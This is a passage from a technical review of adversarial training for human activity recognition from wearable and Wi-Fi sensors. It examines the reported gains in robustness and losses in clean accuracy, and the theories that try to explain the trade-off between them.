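The survey also has a table of "preliminary" results for seven defences, but they are not usable as measurements. For adversarial training in HAR, it lists 87% clean accuracy, 65% robust accuracy under standard attacks and 42% under adaptive attacks. That row cites no original paper for these figures. Other rows cite papers, but none gives the dataset, model or ε, and the survey describes no experiment that produced the adaptive results.

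The comparison between standard and adaptive attacks has another flaw. For adversarial training, the adaptive attack uses a larger ε, so some of the 23-point fall would occur even if the attack method were no stronger. For a certified defence, the table shows a fall of only 6 points, from 68% to 62%, which the survey attributes to the certificate. But the certificate does not cover the attack in that row, because the attack exceeds the certified radius.

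## How large are the gain and the loss in wearable studies?

Sah and Ghasemzadeh were the first to measure the gain and the loss on wearable data, in *Adar*. Their attacks cut a dense network's accuracy on HAPT from 95.1% to 3.4%. Adversarial training raised the network's robustness on adversarial examples by 49.1% "in the worst case" and lowered its clean accuracy by 13.2%.

Clean accuracy falls to about 82% whether the 13.2% loss is in percentage points or a share of the original figure. The gain is much harder to interpret, because the trained network's accuracy under attack could be anywhere from about 5% to about 80%, depending on what "49.1%" and "the worst case" mean.

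### What Adar tested

Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained several kinds of classifier on HAPT's 561 features (the feature domain) and a one-dimensional CNN on raw windows (the signal domain). Among the feature-domain classifiers, the dense network and a linear support vector classifier, which separates activities with flat boundaries in feature space, did particularly well on clean test data.

The attacks were white-box. Besides FGSM and the basic iterative method, Sah and Ghasemzadeh used the one-step target class method. Like FGSM, it takes a single step of size ε, but it lowers the loss for a wrong label of the attacker's choice instead of raising the loss for the correct one:

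x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_target))

The targeted attacks on the dense network used "sitting" as the target label. The one-step method caused more misclassifications overall, but the iterative method got more windows classified as sitting. In an online summary of *Adar*, Sah attributes this to the iterative method's finer changes, which can steer a window towards a particular label.

The adversarial examples computed against the dense network also worked on the other classifiers, and all of them lost accuracy as ε grew. K-nearest neighbours, which labels a window according to the most similar training windows, was the most robust. However, it faced only this transferred attack, and an attack designed against it might have done far more damage, so the result doesn't show that it can replace adversarial training.

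Under attack, the CNN's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 16.8%, roughly what random guessing among six activities would score (about 16.7%). At every ε, the iterative method lowered the CNN's accuracy the most. The dense network's accuracy under attack, 3.4%, was far below chance, which means the attack systematically pushed windows towards wrong labels.

Sah found that a large ε made the one-step method worse at producing its target label, because the added noise completely destroyed the input. The CNN's 16.8% may come from an ε that large. If so, it is weak evidence of the CNN's vulnerability, because no classifier can recover an activity from a signal that no longer contains it.

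Sah also asks whether CNNs might suit activity recognition better, because they were more robust than the dense networks in these tests. Comparing the two drops in accuracy doesn't answer this, because the attacks changed computed features for the dense network but accelerations and rotations for the CNN. Even an identical ε would have allowed different changes.

### What "49.1% in the worst case" could mean

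The abstract of *Adar* doesn't name the attack or the ε used for any of its figures. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* attributes the fall to 3.4% to FGSM. This is plausible, given how much one-step attacks damaged the dense network, but it is a second-hand account. The abstract of Sah's master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Embedded Systems*, which includes the *Adar* work, repeats the figures and the phrase "in the worst case" without explaining them.

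The 49.1% gain could be in percentage points or relative to the network's accuracy under attack before adversarial training. "The worst case" is also ambiguous. It could mean the most damaging attack, presumably the one that gave 3.4%, or the smallest improvement across several attacks. Under the second reading, training helped by at least 49.1% against every attack, but the starting accuracy is unknown, so the table below illustrates this reading with an invented figure of 30%.

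| Meaning of 49.1% | Meaning of "worst case" | Accuracy under attack before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Most damaging attack | 3.4% | 52.5% |
| Percentage points | Smallest improvement | 30% (invented) | 79.1% |
| Relative increase | Most damaging attack | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| Relative increase | Smallest improvement | 30% (invented) | 44.7% |

The gain seems most likely to be a rise from 3.4% to 52.5%. Researchers often write "%" when they mean percentage points, and a rise from 3.4% to 5.1% would hardly be worth reporting as a success. But the 52.5% figure is correct only if Sah and Ghasemzadeh measured the gain under the same attack that produced the 3.4% figure.

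If the gain is in percentage points, the figures give rough limits for accuracy under attack after training. If 3.4% was the lowest accuracy that any attack on the dense network produced, every attack started from at least that figure, so adding 49.1 points gives at least 52.5%. The upper limit is the clean accuracy after training, about 82%, because a network normally does no better under attack than on clean data.

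Even 52.5% might overstate the protection if Sah and Ghasemzadeh reused adversarial examples made against the original network instead of computing new ones against the adversarially trained one. Reused examples are easier to resist. Mądry and colleagues' image network did 14 points better against examples built on a separate copy than against those built on the network itself.

The choice of attack also matters. A network trained and tested only on FGSM examples might still fail under PGD, as FGSM-trained image networks did at large perturbations. *ADS Guard*, a study of sensors that detect whether a building is occupied, provides some evidence that the training attack affects the result. Training on PGD examples gave consistently better results than training on FGSM examples across the architectures tested. A wearable study that used only FGSM might therefore understate the robustness that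 adversarial training can achieve, while overstating the robustness of its own network because the test was weak.

The robustness gained also depends on what the attacker knows. In their later work on wearables, Sah and Ghasemzadeh found that untargeted adversarial examples usually transferred well between systems, while the success of targeted ones ranged from 0% to 80%. Transfer dropped sharply as the attacker's data became less like the target's. If a model already resists most of an attacker's examples without adversarial training, the training can add little robustness, but it lowers clean accuracy just as much.

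### What a loss of 13.2% means

The dense network's clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 81.9% if the 13.2% drop is in percentage points, or to 82.5% if it is relative to the original accuracy, a difference too small to matter here.

The fall in accuracy means that the error rate nearly quadruples, from 4.9% to 18.1%. HAPT windows overlap by half, so a new one begins every 1.28 seconds. At that rate, the average time between wrong labels drops from 26 seconds to 7. Taking a majority vote over neighbouring windows can correct isolated mistakes, but not long runs of them.

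The average also doesn't show which activities the extra errors affect. Suppose the six activities are equally common and the network became worse only at telling sitting from standing. Accuracy on those two would then have fallen by about 40 points, with no change on the other four. A step counter would hardly be affected, but a device that reminds people to stand up would be nearly useless.

The loss could be just as uneven between people. HAPT's standard test set has nine volunteers. If one of them lost 60 points and the other eight lost about 7 each, the average loss would still be 13.2 points. Replacing a single volunteer could therefore change the result by several points, and the abstract gives no margin of error.

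In RobustBench's early leaderboard for images, Mądry and colleagues' network had 7.6 percentage points less clean accuracy than an ordinary one and 44 points more robust accuracy. The wearable figures are of the same order, but this may be a coincidence. Training with a larger ε, or with less weight on clean data, would probably have made the wearable network lose more clean accuracy. Adar's result is one point on a trade-off curve, and other settings could have produced quite different gains and losses.

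### Features are not signals

Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested adversarial training only in the feature domain. Their study therefore did not measure the gain or loss for the CNN, although most newer systems, like the CNN, work from raw readings.

Robustness in the feature domain carries over to some attacks on the signal. If an attacker alters the sensor readings and every resulting feature stays within ε of its original value, a network that resists all feature changes of that size will also resist this attack. But a small change to the readings can produce a large change in a feature. For example, if a feature is the largest reading in a window, an attacker who alters one reading out of 128 may shift that feature well beyond ε while barely affecting the mean. Training against feature changes of up to ε does not ensure that the network will resist such an attack.

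The clean loss may not carry over to training on altered sensor readings either. During feature-domain training, the network also has to classify combinations of features that no movement could produce, which may lower its accuracy on real windows. Training on altered sensor readings would avoid this loss, since the software would compute the features from an actual signal. It might still reduce clean accuracy more overall, because the attacker would have different inputs and a different budget. Only an experiment on raw windows could show which effect is larger.

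### Later studies

Seven years later, Adar still appears to be the only wearable study to report figures for both the robustness gained against ordinary gradient attacks and the clean accuracy lost. Belkhouja and colleagues have also trained time-series models against attacks, but they mainly limit the attacker by signal statistics or by distances that allow stretching in time, so their attack budgets measure something different.

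*New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning* (Belkhouja, 2024) reports little principled work on robustness for time series of any kind, not only wearable data. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* reviews 127 papers, of which 42 concern time-series classification and activity recognition, and only 15 concern defences. The review has no formal meta-analysis for most comparisons because the experimental set-ups, budgets and test protocols differed too much.

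Some recent papers that seem relevant don't measure how adversarial training changes robustness and clean accuracy. *Deep Adversarial Learning with Activity-Based User Discrimination Task for Human Activity Recognition* (2024) uses inertial data, but it uses adversarial learning only to make features less dependent on the wearer. Kurniawan's attack success rates on MHEALTH are for an ordinary network, so they show only how vulnerable a network is before adversarial training.

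*WearGuard* (2025) defends inertial models against attacks, mainly by repairing the signal, and recovers over 85% of clean accuracy. For a model with 95% clean accuracy, that would mean at least about 81% under attack. Comparing this with Adar's 52.5% doesn't show that signal repair works better than adversarial training, because the attacks, data and models differ and the recovery figure doesn't measure how much accuracy the defence loses on clean data.

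*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) measures adversarial training's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under six white-box attacks. But it uses the UCR archive of general time series, so its averages aren't estimates for wearables.

Its settings also show how a mismatch between training and testing can distort the gain. The training examples come from 40 PGD steps. If each step is the same size as in the paper's PGD test, 0.0005, training can move a reading by at most 0.02 from its starting point. The FGSM test moves every reading by 0.1, five times as far, so poor accuracy in that test might mean only that the model never trained on changes that large.

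The table below therefore has only one wearable result, Adar's, which is reported as accuracy. The other rows are macro-F1 scores from Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's Wi-Fi study, which shows how much the loss can vary within a single experiment.

| Data | Models | Training attack | Test attack | Budget | Clean score before and after | Score under attack before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
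| **Wearable:** HAPT features (*Adar*) | Dense network | Unclear | Unclear; perhaps FGSM | Unclear | 95.1% → 81.9% | 3.4% → 52.5%, on the most natural reading |
| **Wi-Fi:** UT-HAR | Three small networks | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | l2, a tenth of the signal's length | 93.8% → 75.4% | No matching figure → 59.5% |
| **Wi-Fi:** UT-HAR | Three large networks | Same | Same | Same | 96.3% → 97.8% | No matching figure → 89.0% |
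| **Wi-Fi:** NTU-HAR | Three small networks | Same | Same | Same | 95.8% → 95.0% | No matching figure → 76.3% |
| **Wi-Fi:** NTU-HAR | Three large networks | Same | Same | Same | 95.7% → 97.6% | No matching figure → 84.2% |

### The Wi-Fi contrast

Wi-Fi sensing uses no device on the body. UT-HAR covers seven activities, including falling, and NTU-HAR covers six. The small networks have between 29,000 and 82,000 weights, and the large ones have between 227,000 and 11.2 million.

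Gopalakrishnan and Hailes set the budget relative to each recording. At their level of 20 decibels, the l2 size of the change may be at most a tenth of the signal's, or 1% of its energy. Stronger signals can therefore be changed more, whereas a fixed ε sets the same limit for all signals. They ran each set-up with five random seeds, so their results have a measure of spread.

On UT-HAR, the small networks lost up to 18.4 points of clean accuracy. This is far more than chance could explain, since their scores after training had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. On NTU-HAR, the same networks lost less than one point. The large networks appeared to improve by 1.5 points on UT-HAR and 1.9 points on NTU-HAR, but these improvements are probably noise. NTU-HAR has only 264 test recordings, so 1.9 points corresponds to about five of them.

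The paper's evidence doesn't settle whether larger models avoid the loss. The version with these results describes the small networks as consistently less robust, but another version, which covers five architectures and four datasets, reports that simple architectures resist attacks better than high-capacity ones. The small networks also differ from the large ones in their input, because they classify a signal that a separate trained network has compressed.

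The results also depend on the training formula. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also tried TRADES, which minimises the ordinary loss on clean inputs plus a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. On UT-HAR, small networks trained with TRADES scored 85.9% on clean inputs, about 10 points higher than with plain adversarial training, and 62.2% under attack, which was slightly higher. TRADES made little difference for the large networks.

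The gain is harder to establish because the paper gives no score under the same attack before adversarial training. It does report that attacks at this budget succeeded 55.8% of the time on UT-HAR and 44.6% on NTU-HAR, averaged over all six networks and three kinds of attack. One of the three attacks had to stay consistent with the physics of the signal and almost never succeeded. If all three had equal weight in the average, the other two must have succeeded on average about 84% of the time on UT-HAR and 67% on NTU-HAR.

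After adversarial training, PGD attacks on UT-HAR succeeded 26.1% of the time against the small networks and 12.2% against the large ones. On NTU-HAR, the rates were 17.7% and 12.3%. This suggests that training lowered attack success by very roughly 65 percentage points on UT-HAR and 50 on NTU-HAR. These estimates are crude because the earlier averages combine PGD with another attack, and targeted goals with untargeted ones.

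On UT-HAR, the small networks scored only 59.5% under attack, despite their respectable 26.1% rate. That rate apparently excludes recordings that the networks misclassified even without an attack, and adversarial training had made those more common.

Physically constraining the attack affects the results more than any choice of model does. Averaged over all budgets, the constrained attack succeeded against ordinary networks only 0.2% of the time on each activity dataset, compared with 57.4% and 47.6% for unconstrained PGD. If an attacker could make only physically constrained changes, adversarial training would add almost no robustness, and the small networks would still lose 18 points of clean performance on UT-HAR.

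## Why would a more robust model be less accurate on clean data?

In the Wi-Fi experiments on UT-HAR, adversarial training lowered the small networks' clean scores by about 18 points but did not lower the large networks' scores, although both learned from the same recordings. Researchers disagree about what causes such losses. Some trace them to the data, in which case no model could avoid them, and developers could not recover the accuracy by recruiting more volunteers or improving the training method. Others blame too little training data, networks that are too small, or how training determines a model's behavior where the data do not. Almost all the evidence comes from images or artificial distributions, so each explanation needs to be tested separately on movement data.

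### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

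Suppose p is 0.95, d is 768 (the number of readings in a HAPT window) and η is 3/√768, or about 0.108. A single weak feature has the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging all 768 reduces the noise to 0.036, a third of the mean, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features, since the strong one is right only 95% of the time.

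An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 2η, about 0.22, can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.22 can't flip its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that at this budget, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

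(p / (1 − p)) · δ

With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Suppose the strong feature is wrong on 50 of 1,000 inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must get at least 40 of those 50 right, which it can do only by following the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. The attacker now flips the weak features on every input. The 950 inputs whose strong feature is right then look just like the original 50, so the classifier follows the weak features, now wrongly, at least 80% of the time. It gets at most 20% of the 950 right, which is 190. To reach 190, it must have made all 10 of its clean mistakes on the original 50, and so none on inputs where the features agree. On those 50, every feature now points to the wrong label, so the classifier gets them all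 wrong. It therefore gets at most 190 of the 1,000 right under attack.

The bound loosens quickly as clean accuracy falls. It allows 76% robust accuracy at 96% clean accuracy, and 95% at 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both. For a linear classifier and a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training produces this kind of classifier, while ordinary training yields over 99% clean and under 1% robust accuracy. Extra data would not help, because the proof assumes full knowledge of the distribution.

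HAPT's 561 computed features could plausibly behave like this, with a few strong indicators of posture and many weak ones that help only in combination. But in the example, the adversarially trained classifier is equally accurate with and without an attack, whereas *Adar*'s dense network probably did about 30 points worse under attack. A conflict between strong and weak features could explain the lost clean accuracy, but the drop under attack must have another cause.

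### Classes that are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness don't conflict if the classes are far enough apart. They call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, measured by the same metric that limits the attacker.

For such data, a classifier can assign each input to the nearest class. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so if an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others. The classifier is therefore right on every input, clean or attacked, as long as the classes are more than twice the budget apart.

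Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in four image datasets. In CIFAR10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the l-infinity norm, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, that distance is 0.094, three times the budget, after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

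The two classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and the bell curves of its weak features extend indefinitely. Their theorem also requires an attack budget as large as the distance between a weak feature's two class means. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on standard image datasets comes from current training methods and isn't inherent.

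That conclusion may not hold beyond the dataset, because classes can be separated in a finite sample even when they are not separated in the underlying distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare if none appears in the test set. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) measured distances between the features that image networks compute and found that, with every training method it tried, classes spread more widely than they were separated. Images from different classes can be well separated as pixels and still overlap in the representation that the final layer uses. This doesn't refute the theorem, but it helps explain why trained networks fall short of what it shows is possible.

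The theorems of Tsipras and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues are compatible. A loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable where classes overlap or lie too close together for the perturbation budget, but it is avoidable in principle where they are more than twice the budget apart. Recent theory is consistent with both theorems. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified network on classes with bell-curve distributions, which overlap, and proves that in all but the simplest case, adversarial training leaves the clean error above the best possible value even with unlimited data.

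### Are sitting and standing far enough apart?

For wearable data, the answer probably depends on the pair of activities. A model has to tell sitting from standing mainly by the direction of gravity. If a phone at the waist tilts by 10 degrees when its wearer sits down, the reading on its front-to-back axis changes by sin 10°, or 0.17 g, and the other readings hardly change. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 g can move both postures to the same midpoint, where no classifier can be right about both. With a budget of 0.02 g, the two postures stay well apart. Standing and lying differ by about 1 g on some axes, so neither budget is large enough to make them overlap.

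This overlap alone could produce a loss as large as *Adar*'s 13.2%. With six equally common activities, a model that could only guess whether someone was sitting or standing would lose up to 17 points of overall accuracy. Without results for each activity, we can't tell whether the overlap caused the loss.

Differences between people make the classes even harder to separate. If one person wears the phone 10 degrees further back than another, data from the first person standing may resemble data from the second person sitting. The classes might then be well separated for each wearer but overlap in the pooled data. In *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* (2026), accuracy on people absent from the training data ranged from 61.9% to 88.7%, depending on the participant.

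Labels that change over time cause a different problem, because two almost identical windows can have different labels. A person moves continuously from sitting to standing, but the label switches at a single point. Giving the transition its own label, as HAPT does, replaces that one switch with two. Discarding windows near a switch makes the classes look better separated in the dataset than they are in the actual movement.

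Geissler, Nshimyimana and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Confusion*, found direct evidence of ambiguity in six wearable datasets. In each dataset, all six models they tested misclassified some of the same windows. The causes included activities that share the same motions, people fidgeting during supposedly static activities, and inconsistently labeled transitions. For windows like these, the separation argument can fail even without an attacker.

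In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa report that many HAPT windows with different labels are less than 1.5 apart in the l-infinity norm, while one standard attack often changes a signal by more than that. They argue that training on these altered signals lowers clean accuracy because some of them really belong to another class.

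Image researchers often argue that a classifier can be both robust and accurate because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs. There is no equivalent argument for accelerometer signals. Geissler and colleagues note that people interpret images and text easily but find sensor signals obscure. A change that looks negligible on a plot might therefore erase the only difference between two activities.

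### Too few people to learn from

Even if the classes are separated, training may not find the robust classifier. Yang and colleagues' construction needs the distance from an input to everything its class could contain, including movements by people nobody has recorded, but training data contain only a sample of the class.

On CIFAR10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. For an ordinary network, the figures were 100% and 93.81%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network was right on about 93% of training images and 43.51% of test images. It was therefore both accurate and robust on the images it had seen, and most of its errors on test images came from poor generalisation.

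Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robustness can require far more examples than clean accuracy does. In their main model, each of the two classes is a bell-shaped cloud of points around its own mean, and the two means are opposite each other.

Suppose a linear classifier has 768 inputs, each with a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 2. Its weights are the values of a single training example from the +1 class. Each weight is a poor estimate of the class mean, but on clean data the errors mostly cancel. The score for a new example from that class averages about 768 with a standard deviation of about 124, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

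Errors in the weights don't cancel under attack, because an l-infinity attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and random errors increase that sum. Learning from one example is enough for clean accuracy, but it gives a sum of about 1,376. With ε = 0.7, the average score falls to about −195 and the classifier gets only about 6% of inputs right. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the weights are less noisy and the sum falls to about 792. The average score under the same attack is then about 214, and the classifier gets more than 99% of inputs right.

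Schmidt and colleagues proved a general version for noise that grows with the number of inputs, d. A single example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness is between

c · ε²√d / log d and c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. No training algorithm can do better than the lower limit. Doubling the budget roughly quadruples the number of examples needed, and moving from a HAPT window of 768 numbers to an MHEALTH window of 11,500 roughly triples or quadruples it. In a second model, whose inputs are all +1 or −1, one example is enough for both goals, because the classifier can undo any small change by rounding. Sensor readings vary continuously, so rounding offers no such easy escape.

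Later theoretical work has not lowered the apparent data requirement. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews results in which guarantees for robust learning inevitably get worse as the number of inputs grows, unless the data have additional structure.

In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a more hopeful result for unlimited data and a fully flexible classifier. Under these conditions, adversarial training moves the boundary between two classes by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. They say Tsipras and colleagues' theorem is about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two results don't conflict, because Morris and colleagues assume that the data vary continuously, while Tsipras and colleagues' strong feature takes only two values.

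A small movement of the boundary can still change many labels if many windows lie close to it, as they may between sitting and standing. The finite-data version of the theorem also requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For 768 inputs and an ε of 0.1, even the smallest exponent gives about 10^1152 examples, far more than any dataset could contain. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem's guarantee does not extend to a dataset the size of HAPT.

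HAPT's standard training set has only 21 people. In *Scaling laws in wearable human activity recognition* (2025), Hoddes, Bijamov and colleagues trained networks on unlabelled phone recordings from 60 people and found that adding people improved results more steeply than adding data from the same people. In *Human Activity Recognition Based on Electrocardiogram Data Only* (2025), which used a different kind of signal, accuracy also rose with more people, from 54% with 18 training subjects per activity to 72% with 37. If ordinary accuracy still depends this much on the number of people, robust accuracy probably does too.

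Lack of data is therefore a good explanation for *Adar*'s low accuracy under attack, but a less complete one for its loss of accuracy on clean data. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem limits robust accuracy, and does not imply that a model trained for robustness must become less accurate on unaltered inputs.

### How correct extra examples can do harm

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains one way a model can lose clean accuracy. It shows that adding perfectly labelled examples to a small training set can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, even when some model of the same kind makes no errors.

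Their simplest case is a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of three inputs. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0.1, 2) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. The training method picks the one with the smallest l2 norm, (0, 0, 2).

If we now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is 1.1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.55, 0.55, 2). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.45, but the error in the second rises from 0.1 to 0.45. If the first input has a variance of 1 in real data and the second has a variance of 10, squared error in the second weight counts ten times as much. The average squared error on ordinary inputs then rises from 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to about 0.20 + 2.03 = 2.23.

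Raghunathan and colleagues give an exact condition for such harm. Let v be the weights that the extra examples add to the fitted model, w the part of the true weights that all the training data still leave undetermined, and Σ the table of variances and covariances of the inputs. The reduction in error from the extra examples is

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term is never negative and measures the benefit of the extra information. The second term can be negative because the method's preference for small weights spreads that information in the wrong directions. In the example, the terms are 3.33 and −4.46, so the error rises by 1.13. The second term would be zero if all inputs varied equally and independently. It would also be zero if the training data determined every weight, so enough varied data removes the harm.

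Adversarial training also adds examples, since it requires the same answer throughout a small region around each training input. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a curve fitted to a staircase. From a few points, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is close to the staircase everywhere. When the curve must also be flat around each training point, it follows the steps where there are many points but swings far from the staircase where there are few. In a wearable dataset, brief transitions and people who move unusually would have few examples, so they might lose the most clean accuracy.

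If this is the cause, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it does on CIFAR10. Tsipras and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on images. With few training examples, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but with more examples it began to reduce accuracy. The two findings might describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite an analysis by Min and others in which, for small attack budgets, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. For budgets large enough to change the correct answer, the loss never disappears. Nobody appears to have measured this curve for wearable data, so it isn't clear whether doubling HAPT's 21 training volunteers would reduce the loss or increase it.

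Difficult examples may add to the problem. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that attacks make inputs near a class boundary much harder to learn but barely affect inputs far from it. With the standard loss, the size of a training correction is roughly 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. An attack that lowers the correct label's raw score from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the correction from 0.38 to 0.48, but one that lowers the score from 5 to 4.6 raises it only from 0.007 to 0.010.

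On CIFAR10, the adversarially trained network began to fit the hardest 10,000 images late in training, just as its robust accuracy on test images began to fall. Lee and colleagues conclude that it was memorising those images. A network trained on wearable data could plausibly memorise the ambiguous windows that Geissler and colleagues found. But Lee and colleagues' main evidence concerns robust accuracy, so it only indirectly supports any explanation of the loss in clean accuracy.

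### Networks that are too small

A robust classifier may also be too complex for the network. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task with many inputs, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and to its opposite otherwise. With enough inputs, the sign of their sum is the right label almost every time. An attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can easily flip that sign, because the average input favours the correct label by only 0.02. Every linear classifier is vulnerable to this attack. A classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 removes the attacker's changes and keeps its clean accuracy.

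A simple classifier that adds up a chosen subset of the inputs becomes more accurate on clean data but less robust as the subset grows. A developer who tried only such classifiers would see a trade-off and might wrongly blame the data. Rounding the inputs easily removes this trade-off, but Nakkiran also constructs problems in which the robust classifier must be exponentially more complex than the ordinary one.

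Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited network size explains the loss of accuracy on images, since large networks can fit even randomly labelled training data. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR10 network supports this view, because it fitted nearly all its training images, both clean and attacked. The argument is weaker for wearables, where developers keep networks small to save battery. Hoddes and colleagues used networks with between 1 million and 63 million weights, but they mention one wearable design whose largest version has 165,000. They also argue that extra training data stopped helping after a certain point in earlier work because the model was too small to benefit.

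Network size alone can't explain the Wi-Fi results, since the small networks that lost so much accuracy on UT-HAR lost almost none on NTU-HAR. The large networks' results are evidence that a substantial loss was avoidable on those two datasets at that budget, because a loss forced by the data would have affected every network.

Another Wi-Fi study found that adversarial training doesn't always lower clean accuracy. In *SecureSense* (2022), an ordinary activity recognition model had 96.6% clean accuracy, and four variants of adversarial training gave between 91.7% and 98.1%. The data were the same in every case, so the differences came from training. Weak training attacks may explain some of the high clean accuracies, but the variant with 98.1% also kept 93.9% accuracy under FGSM at an ε of 0.1, compared with 35.6% for the ordinary model.

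### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about what would reduce the clean loss:

| Cause of the loss | Effect of more training volunteers | Effect of a larger network | Fit to attacked training windows | Where the loss should be greatest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities too close together for the budget | Loss remains | Loss remains | Poor where activities overlap | Similar pairs, such as sitting and standing |
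| Weak features that an attacker can reverse | Loss remains | Loss remains | Good only if the network memorises | Activities that differ only in many small ways |
| Too few people, or extra examples fitted badly | Loss eventually shrinks | Little change | Good | Rare activities and unusual wearers |
| Network too small | Loss remains or grows | Loss shrinks | Poor | Activities with complicated boundaries |

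To test them, researchers would need a dataset with many more people than HAPT. Geissler and colleagues list HASC, which covers six everyday activities and has 540 participants. Researchers could set aside 100 people for testing and train on groups of 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400. Using three network sizes, four training conditions (ordinary training and adversarial training at three attack budgets in physical units) and five random starts for each combination would take 360 training runs. Repeating some runs with the total number of windows held constant would separate the effect of more people from the effect of more data.

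If the loss falls towards zero as people are added, the likely cause is a lack of data. If it levels off above zero for the small networks but not for the large ones, the small networks lack capacity. If it levels off at the same value for all network sizes, the cause is probably the data themselves, although 400 people may be too few to rule out a later fall. Accuracy on the training windows, with and without an attack, would be a second check, because a network trained on too little data can usually fit those windows but one that is too small can't.

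A smaller experiment on HAPT could test whether the overlap between sitting and standing causes the loss of clean accuracy. Researchers would train ordinary and adversarial models once with the usual labels and once with the two postures merged into one. If merging them removes most of the loss, then most of it came from that pair. Repeating the test at several perturbation budgets would show whether the loss begins when the budget is near half the measured distance between the postures, as the separation argument implies.

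Neither experiment separates a shortage of data from the mechanism that Raghunathan and colleagues describe, because data from more people should help in both cases. Developers could separate the two by changing the training method while keeping the same labelled recordings. If using TRADES or adding unlabelled recordings reduces the loss of clean accuracy, the labelled data were enough for a more accurate model, and ordinary adversarial training had failed to find it.

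## Do distances borrowed from images suit movement signals?

Taha Belkhouja, Janardhan Rao Doppa and their co-authors blame l2 and l-infinity budgets for some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses on time series. They argue for time series in general, as they did for HAPT, that a change within the budget can produce a signal that belongs to another class, and that training on this signal under the old label teaches the network to misclassify it.

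If they are right, a better measure of change could recover some clean accuracy without giving up robustness. The group has proposed three training methods based on this idea. TSA-STAT limits changes in a window's statistics. DTW-AR uses dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that lets one signal stretch or shift in time to match another. RO-TS uses a measure related to DTW in the min-max problem.

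### How close are the activities in WISDM?

Belkhouja and colleagues report in their DTW-AR paper that some WISDM windows from different activities lie within an l2 distance of 2. FGSM and PGD need an ε of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of windows. An attacker with that budget could turn some windows into exact copies of windows with another label.

The comparison makes sense only if ε is also an l2 limit, which the paper doesn't specify. A 10-second WISDM window holds 600 numbers, so an l-infinity ε of 2 would allow an l2 change of up to 49. The same group's paper on TSA-STAT, *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, suggests that an l2 limit is more likely. There, FGSM's changes to chlorine measurements had an average l2 size of about 0.3 at an ε of 0.3. Each signal has 166 readings, so changing every reading by 0.3 would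 have given an l2 size of 3.9.

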